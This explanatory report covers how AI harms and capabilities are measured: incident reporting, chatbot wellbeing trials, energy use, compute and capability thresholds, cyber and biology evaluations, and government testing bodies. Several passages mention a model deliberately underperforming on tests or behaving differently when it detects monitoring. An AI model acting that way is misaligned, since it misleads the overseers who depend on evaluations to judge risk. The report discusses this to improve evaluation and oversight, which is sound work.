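Aviation has both good incident reports and a good measure of exposure. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each American accident report in its system. A separate system holds more than a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others, according to Turri and Dzombak. Airlines also record how far they carry passengers, so analysts can calculate deaths per passenger mile. This rate has fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, which took aviation as its model.

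Reporting systems can miss most of the harm they are meant to record. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Many of the systems relied on doctors to report voluntarily. If the reported share rose from 6% to 12%, the number of reports would double even if the drugs were no more harmful.

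AI incident databases have mostly depended on reports from the public, volunteer work and irregular donations, as CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* observed in 2024. Some companies now have a legal duty to report:

- In the European Union, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.
- In California, large AI developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
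- In the United States as a whole, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021.

The driving rule comes closest to aviation, because operators such as Waymo also publish the miles their cars drive, so anyone can calculate crashes per mile. California's rule mainly covers catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model, so a false facial recognition match that led to an arrest would not qualify. The reports are also confidential, and the state's first public summary is not due until 2027.

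### Psychological effects of chatbots

Mandatory reporting works best for events with a date and an identifiable victim. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites the AIID's editors, who ask how an incident report can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them. For example, if chatbots made millions of people slightly lonelier, no single user would have an incident to report.

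Researchers can learn more about harm from records of conversations than from news reports. In a 2025 study described by Stanford HAI, Zhang and colleagues examined more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion app. They found six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse, privacy violations and harm related to self-injury. But the excerpts came from one community, so the study can't show how common these harms are among all users. It also can't show how the users would have felt without the app.

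*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 981 people, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

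In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is weak evidence of harm, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial compares kinds of chatbot use and can't show whether people would be better off without one. To find out, researchers could ask a randomly chosen group of regular users to stop for several months. Even that trial would probably be too small to detect an effect on suicide, which is rare, so investigators would still need individual case reports.

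### Undisclosed AI in political videos

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026, during the midterm campaign. *Fortune* reported that more than 70% of them did not disclose this. This is good evidence that many campaigns used AI without telling viewers, but the true share of undisclosed videos could be quite different from 70%.

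The sample can contain only videos that researchers found and recognised as AI-made, which is easier when a video is labelled, so it may miss convincing fakes without labels. Suppose 66 of the 220 videos had labels and 154 did not. If the researchers found every labelled video but only half of the unlabelled ones, the true number of unlabelled videos would be 308, or 82% of the total. The sample could instead overstate the unlabelled share if the researchers mostly examined videos that viewers had already complained about. A random sample of all political videos, checked by the same method, would reduce that bias but would still miss fakes that nobody can recognise.

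A missing label does not show that a video misled anyone. A campaign might use AI to generate a cheering crowd for the background or to invent a confession by its opponent, and each would count as one undisclosed video. The sample can't include messages that circulate only in private groups, and it contains no information about how viewers voted. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show a video to a random group of voters and compare their views with those of a similar group that had not seen it.

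### Energy and water

Companies can measure the electricity their AI systems use, even though this use causes no incident unless something breaks. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025), a study done at Google, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The higher figure also includes the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling.

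The International Energy Agency (2025) estimates in *Energy and AI* that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The two figures are for very different things:

| | Google's figure per prompt | The agency's total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | 415 terawatt-hours a year |
| AI use covered | The median text prompt in one app | All AI in data centres, including training |
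| Other computing | None | Video streaming, e-mail, storage and everything else |
| Users' own devices | Left out | Left out |

Ten billion median prompts a day would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of the 415 terawatt-hours used by data centres. This calculation leaves out training, video generation and agents that work for hours, so it doesn't measure AI's full share. The median also doesn't reflect how much energy the largest requests use. If 99 requests use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long agent task uses 100, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 1.24. The 415 terawatt-hours overstates AI's use because it includes computing unrelated to AI.

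The water figure depends even more on what it includes. Google counts the water its data centres consume for cooling, but power stations consume water too. Shehabi and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, while generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion, or about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At this rate, generating the electricity for a median Gemini prompt would consume another 1.1 millilitres, four times Google's figure. Neither figure accounts for whether the water came from a region short of it, which matters more to the people who live there than the national total.

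### Monitoring after release

Some harms could come to light sooner if organisations kept measuring their AI systems in use, as well as running the safety tests that many developers carry out before release. Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities. They divide the monitoring of AI systems into six kinds:

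- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operation: whether the service runs consistently
- human factors: how people and the system affect each other
- security: whether the system is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it benefits people more widely

They also document problems that affect all six kinds: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility, rapid change, weak incentives and limited resources. Poor visibility means each organisation involved has only part of the information. Suppose a hospital buys a program that uses another company's language model to draft discharge letters, and one week the letters start to leave out a drug.

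| Who | What they can see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, which operates the program | Patients, letters and complaints | That the model has changed |
| The program's maker | Requests and drafts | What happened to the patients |
| The model's developer | The change to the model | What its customers use the model for |
| Outside researchers | Published tests and news reports | Logs, training data and unreported harm |

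Sharing information would help, but the participants named several obstacles. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share. Companies also have little incentive to publish incidents that could expose them to lawsuits or help competitors. Some participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Other problems would remain even if everyone shared their data. An organisation needs correct answers to compare with a system's output to notice that the system has become less accurate, and in real use these often arrive late or never. Pop-up surveys may get answers mainly from dissatisfied users. Employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is monitoring it. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't retract them,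 and there may be no central organisation that can observe how people use the model.

Rao and colleagues drew on published papers and notes on what workshop participants said, so their evidence shows which problems specialists recognise but not how common or serious each one is. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material in the papers. This could mean that researchers have neglected them, or it could reflect who attended the workshops.

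The specialists repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, from field studies to incident monitoring. NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but the hospital's problem arose in use, so these wouldn't help it. The hospital could ask in its contract for notice of every model change, and compare a random sample of letters with patients' records before and after each change. Dividing the number of errors by the number of letters checked would give it an error rate as well as a count of complaints.

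## Rules that are triggered by a measurement

Harm can be counted only after it happens, so lawmakers and companies also base rules on things they can measure earlier. A threshold is a measured value at which a law or a company's policy requires some action. Laws on advanced AI mostly set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while company safety policies set them for dangerous abilities.

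### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each, which makes six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

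6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A second estimate comes from the hardware. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed in practice. Then 10,000 of these chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need about 104 days to train this model. An official who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check whether the two estimates agree.

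Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the same training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth as many. Since several leading companies keep their parameter counts secret, regulators depend on what the companies tell them.

### From compute to legal duties

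The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is well above that threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

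The same model would fall outside California's law on frontier models, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. To reach that threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the developer can contest the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
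| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

The last row comes from Anthropic's (2026) framework, which recommended what a law should cover. A developer would have to meet both conditions to be covered. The financial condition would therefore exempt a university or a small company that trains one large model, and a rich company would be exempt if its models stayed below 10²⁵ operations.

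Lawmakers chose compute partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold affects few companies. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Regulators can also apply the rule without first settling which benchmark measures danger.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

After the main stage of training, developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning. Both the AI Act and California's law count this later training, but the formula above leaves it out. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. The model then generates another 2 trillion tokens and learns from them, at about eight operations per parameter and token (two to generate and six to learn). That adds 1.6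 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so a developer who left out the later training would wrongly place the model below it. Reinforcement learning can also add much more ability per operation than the earlier stage, so two models with the same total may differ greatly in what they can do.

No training threshold counts the compute used to run a finished model. Yet AISI's cybersecurity tests showed that a model can do things with a large token budget that it can't do with a small one.

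More efficient training methods let capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years. The law would cover the first model but not the second, even though they are equally capable. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, putting more ordinary models above a fixed threshold.

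These are good reasons not to treat 10²⁵ operations as a measure of danger, but compute can still help decide which models to examine first. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 30 of them exceed the threshold, and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million. Evaluating all 1,000 would cost $1 billion, while evaluating the 30 would cost $30 million. Missing a model that should have been evaluated is a more serious error than paying for an unnecessary evaluation, so the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold matters, and the threshold needs revising as methods improve.

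A single threshold also can't suit every field. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model might be dangerous too.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

California's law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The law uses compute to determine which companies need capability thresholds, but the companies set the thresholds themselves.

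Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

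OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

None of these definitions contains a number, so a company has to decide which test results would show that a model fits the definition. Most of the disagreement arises from this decision.

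### Ruling an ability out

A company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound on the model's ability, meaning evidence that it can't do a particular dangerous task. Testing that task directly is usually unacceptable, so evaluators test an easier one that it would require. For example, someone who could develop a new weapon could also answer hard questions about laboratory methods, so a model that fails those questions probably can't develop the weapon. Passing doesn't establish whether the model can develop the weapon, so it gives the company no upper bound.

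A failure is convincing only if the evaluator gave the model suitable tools and a large enough budget, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

Such tests lose their value as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability passes the test 95% of the time. The table shows how the result should change that estimate:

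| Chance that the model has the ability | If 20% of models without it pass | If 90% of models without it pass |
|---|---|---|
| After a failed test | 0.7% | 5% |
| After a passed test | 35% | 10.5% |

In the first case, a failure is very reassuring. In the second, nearly every model passes, so a pass barely changes the estimate. The evaluator then needs a harder test, and each new test costs more than the last.

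### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did so well on the tests for automated AI research that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. Anthropic then based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, who said the model could not fully automate the work of a remote entry-level researcher.

Even if the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of the company's researchers disagreeing. A bigger weakness is that people can share the same mistake, as the programmers in METR's first trial did when they judged their own speed.

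METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports, since the release, that the model had automated any key area of research. A lack of reports is only informative after people have used a model for some time, so it can't help a company decide whether to release the model.

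METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic failed to consider in its argument that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. The survey question was about full replacement, so 16 honest answers of "no" would not have revealed such a speed-up.

### What has replaced the old tests

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Companies now rely on other evidence: the pace of progress on a capability index, assessments by outside evaluators with access to internal records, exercises in which experts work with the model, and simulations that more closely resemble the dangerous activity.

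They have also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capability, and took precautions on that basis. Under such a policy, a saturated test leads to more safeguards, whereas a company that waits for proof of danger would release the model without them.

Another response is to rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated definitions for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new research definition harder to follow but acceptable. He objected that the weapons definition had become narrower, since it now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise and excludes other ways it might help. A narrower definition is easier to test against, but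 a judgment of "not crossed" in November rules out less than the same judgment would have in the spring.

A threshold rule helps only if the safeguards it requires work. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers meant to stop misuse for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### The simulated network

AISI's latest cybersecurity test shows what passing a test can establish when the test closely resembles the ability it is meant to measure. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has no deliberately planted way in and has stronger controls than an earlier simulation, which a model first completed in April.

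Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said that this result supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The result fits the second description in OpenAI's definition much better than the first. The second describes an attack on a hardened target from a general goal, while the first requires success against many real systems. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on this network. The success rate on other networks is much less certain, because AISI tested only one of this kind.

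The conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version. That was the right choice for measuring ability, since safeguards can fail, but the result doesn't describe what an ordinary user can do.

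The lack of defenders in Zero Energy may matter most. In Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on every short challenge in two categories of attack but on only 52% of those about evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without defenders, Zero Energy didn't test evasion, the skill in which GPT-6 Astra had improved least. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw eleven from the same model. The two organisations used different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a company could have cited either one.

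The evidence for a Critical rating is still strong enough to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network was a real obstacle, and the Astra models overcame it without help. Treating the Astra models as Critical when they fall slightly short would mean some unnecessary precautions, but underrating them could expose companies and public services to attack.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November, about two weeks before AISI published its results. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as at release, but it doesn't require OpenAI to withhold the model.

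Zero Energy can no longer provide an upper bound for OpenAI's next models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic faced the opposite decision with Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, and judged that it had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main findings:

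- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.
- The model was very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

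The low feasibility scores are the best evidence that the model is below the threshold, since even experts could not use it to produce a workable plan. But they are an upper bound only for 16 hours of work, and a determined group could take months. The participants' own opinions are weaker evidence, for the same reason as the survey of 16. The trial with 153 novices doesn't settle the matter either, because it tested older models on basic laboratory work, whereas CB-2 concerns what models can do in place of experts.

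Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but not with how the company reached it. The estimate of 15 days is 1.8 times the previous one, and Anthropic hadn't made clear what figure would have counted as crossing the threshold. He describes such decisions as gathering data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump. The scores are low partly because the model makes errors of judgment, and someone may find a way around those errors. Anthropic's own account supports this worry, because the teams ran into practical problems that came from the products and tools around the model, not necessarily from the model itself. Better tools could therefore raise the scores without a new model, and a test that a company runs only once, before release, would miss the change.

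Gradual progress creates a different difficulty, because a company that compares each moderately better model mainly with its predecessor can always conclude that little has changed. In September, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low partly because Mythos 5.1's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends", but a steadily rising trend will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened, and he rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic made that decision only days after METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

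Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by stating before each test which results would be decisive, for example a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from any team. It could also repeat the exercise whenever the tools improve substantially. A fixed threshold would give the company a reason to design exercises that produce scores just below it, so someone else would have to choose the tasks and the graders.

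## What public monitoring of AI has achieved

A government could choose the tasks and graders itself if it employed people who know how to measure AI. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build this expertise. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that these governments would measure.

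### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark argued that AI kept surprising governments. Companies had widely deployed facial recognition, for example, before officials had the information or tools to scrutinise it. Governments manage the economy with regular inflation figures and plan roads with traffic counts, but they mostly learned about AI by occasionally convening experts.

The proposal covers both AI systems in use and abilities still in development. Officials would test commercial products for bias and other faults, and fund new tests where none existed. They would also follow research papers, benchmark scores and computing costs, and assess how mature AI was in fields such as medical diagnosis and cyberattack. Whittlestone and Clark suggested eight pilot projects, most of which now have a rough equivalent:

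| Pilot suggested in 2021 | Closest effort by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Check whom AI datasets represent, and fill the gaps | NIST's older tests of facial recognition, which compare error rates rather than datasets |
| Compare countries' strengths in AI research | The AI Index, run by a university |
| Hold competitions that measure progress | NIST's blind tests of models on unpublished data |
| Fund better assessment methods | Guidance and software from government testing bodies |
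| Track AI's use in particular work tasks | A British pilot study of workers' productivity |
| Monitor concrete cases of harm | The OECD's monitor, and reporting duties in the EU and California |
| Monitor adoption by sector | The US Census Bureau's business survey |
| Monitor who controls talent, computing and data | The EU's rule that developers report models above a compute threshold |

They expected governments to use the results in six ways: to check that products obey the law, rank products so that companies compete to improve them, standardise impact assessments, compare countries, direct research funding, and get early warning of risks and opportunities.

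In 2018 the Gender Shades project measured the error rates of commercial facial analysis software and found that it performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM used the results to update its system. It is therefore clear what the project measured, who used the results and what changed, which are worth establishing for any monitoring programme. Gender Shades had built on a dataset and method from NIST, which later tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities.

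### The AI Index

The AI Index has collected statistics on AI since 2017. IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the Index's staff presenting the latest edition to a policy audience in Washington. The Index reaches officials, but its effect on their decisions is much harder to trace.

A finding from Stanford HAI suggests that publicizing a problem may not be enough to solve it. The institute checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. The second group includes BBQ, which tests for social bias, and HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 capability results but only five of the 63 safety and responsibility results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers also run their own safety tests, but outsiders can't compare models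 on tests that only one company uses.

The 2024 and 2025 editions had already reported this gap, and it persists. Companies have also become less open in general. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM probably had a stronger reason to act because researchers had named its product and published its error rates, which gave customers something more specific to complain about than a missing test result.

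Whittlestone and Clark worried that indexes run by universities and think tanks would lack government data and might not last. The AI Index has lasted nine years, but CSET's dataset on AI companies ended in May 2026, so the worry was reasonable.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems that an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal information. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, goes further by testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before release under voluntary agreements, as Sandle reported for Reuters. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

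The UK's AI Security Institute measures the dangerous abilities of AI models and how well their safeguards work. It had tested more than 30 leading models by the time of its first trends report, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. The institute also found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government could use that figure to estimate how long it has to prepare before an ability becomes available without the developer's safeguards.

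In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. But Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos to the public. Similarly, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical before the institute published its Zero Energy results. The published results supported both decisions but came too late to influence them, although the institute may have influenced them privately.

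The clearest result of public monitoring has been fixes to AI products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the British institute's American counterpart had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These tests made OpenAI's products safer, but OpenAI did not have to pass them to sell the products.

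The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, wants a regulator with that power. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's July report, which praises the AI Security Institute's technical skill but finds that it depends on voluntary cooperation and is disconnected from regulatory action. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a natural way for their proposal to fail would be for the measurement body to have poor links to policy. Relying on voluntary access also gives the AI Security Institute a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it tests.

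eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain had not announced compulsory testing before release, though a minister told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it would help. A legal right to test models would not guarantee access to them, because a foreign developer could decide not to offer its model in Britain, or its own government could stop it from sharing the model. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's warning that Britain may be unable to rely even on its allies for access.

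### The American centre and the unpublished framework

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to models before and after release. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now called CAISSI. The commerce secretary assigned it to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, and it drafted NIST's benchmark guidance.

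The White House has since become more involved in testing. At the start of August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

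Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September for records about the Trump administration's AI testing framework, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group that month. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government said in a letter of 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework.

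Some secrecy is justified, because publishing test questions would spoil the tests and could help attackers. But Protect Democracy had also asked for the government's legal authority and the identity of its "trusted partners", and the government could probably disclose both without revealing any questions.

The centre has become less independent and less open. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although NIST still issued draft guidance on uplift studies in November. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

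In June, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *Lawfare*'s *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government withholds its testing rules, so outsiders can't check whether test results justified these decisions.

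### International efforts

The American and British bodies belong to an international network that NIST's centre founded in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In February 2026 the members agreed on a first list of good practices for measuring AI. Evaluators can use these practices, but each government decides what to do about the results. NIST also intends to use the network to advocate for American interests, so members may agree more easily on how to calculate a margin of error than on which dangers to test for.

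In the International AI Safety Report, experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review existing evidence for 30 countries and international bodies, without doing any testing of their own. An interim version appeared in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a similar scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025.

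Neither group tells governments which policies to adopt, so it is hard to attribute any decision to them. They are probably most useful to countries that have no testing body of their own. Both groups also depend on what others publish, so they will have less evidence to review if the American centre keeps its results secret.

### Tests tailored to one organisation

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for organisations that want to test the AI they use. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts with its own goals and, in four stages, chooses "events", in which it tests the system, and "tools" for collecting data. The events and tools produce results on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For example, a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters might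 test the system on old cases, observe doctors using it for a month, and collect data on drugs missing from the letters and on time saved.

This would give the hospital much more relevant evidence than a general benchmark. But if another hospital chose different events and blocks, nobody could use the results to compare the two programs. NIST released the draft, AI 200-2, on 7 August and took comments until 6 October, so it is too early to look for decisions the draft has changed.

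### An estimate that influenced spending

British plans for AI in public services show that a measurement can influence a decision without being good evidence for it. The government's 2025 Spending Review committed to a large increase in digital and AI investment, informed by estimates of savings and productivity gains of up to £45 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*.

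In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute examined the evidence for claims about AI productivity in the public sector and found it limited and often uncertain. Most studies measured time or money saved, but not the quality of services or whether everyone benefited. Some relied on workers' own estimates. Others used language models to judge which tasks language models could do, which is circular. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) adds that many estimates did not properly account for the technology's lifetime cost.

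These omissions can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool saves a department £10 million of staff time a year but costs £4 million to run, and staff spend £3 million worth of time correcting its mistakes. The net saving is £3 million, and the public benefits only if staff use the time they save for something valuable.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends publishing ranges instead of single figures, using several methods, and tracking error rates and user satisfaction as well as costs. It also calls for more independent research. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes one such study, a pilot that measures how much AI helps a representative sample of British workers with common tasks. The pilot is a better basis for estimating time savings than asking a model, but it would not show whether public services improve.

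### More measurement or better oversight of it?

Whittlestone and Clark's case for more public investment has become stronger since 2021. They predicted that if governments did not build their own capacity to measure AI, companies would fund measurement that served commercial interests. Governments have built some capacity, so events since then don't fully test the prediction, but much of the best data on how people use AI comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't have to keep publishing it.

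In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that more and better tests are not enough. Following Goodhart's law, they expect any measure to become less reliable once developers and models adapt to it. They compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and changed how its cars ran. A model might learn to behave differently during tests even if nobody designed it to.

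They therefore want oversight bodies to examine their own instruments regularly. Warning signs include a sudden jump to the top of a benchmark, shrinking differences between the best systems, and scores that rise without any improvement in real use. Several evaluators with different incentives would check one another, and every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. When a test failed, the body would ask which of its assumptions had been wrong instead of just writing a harder test.

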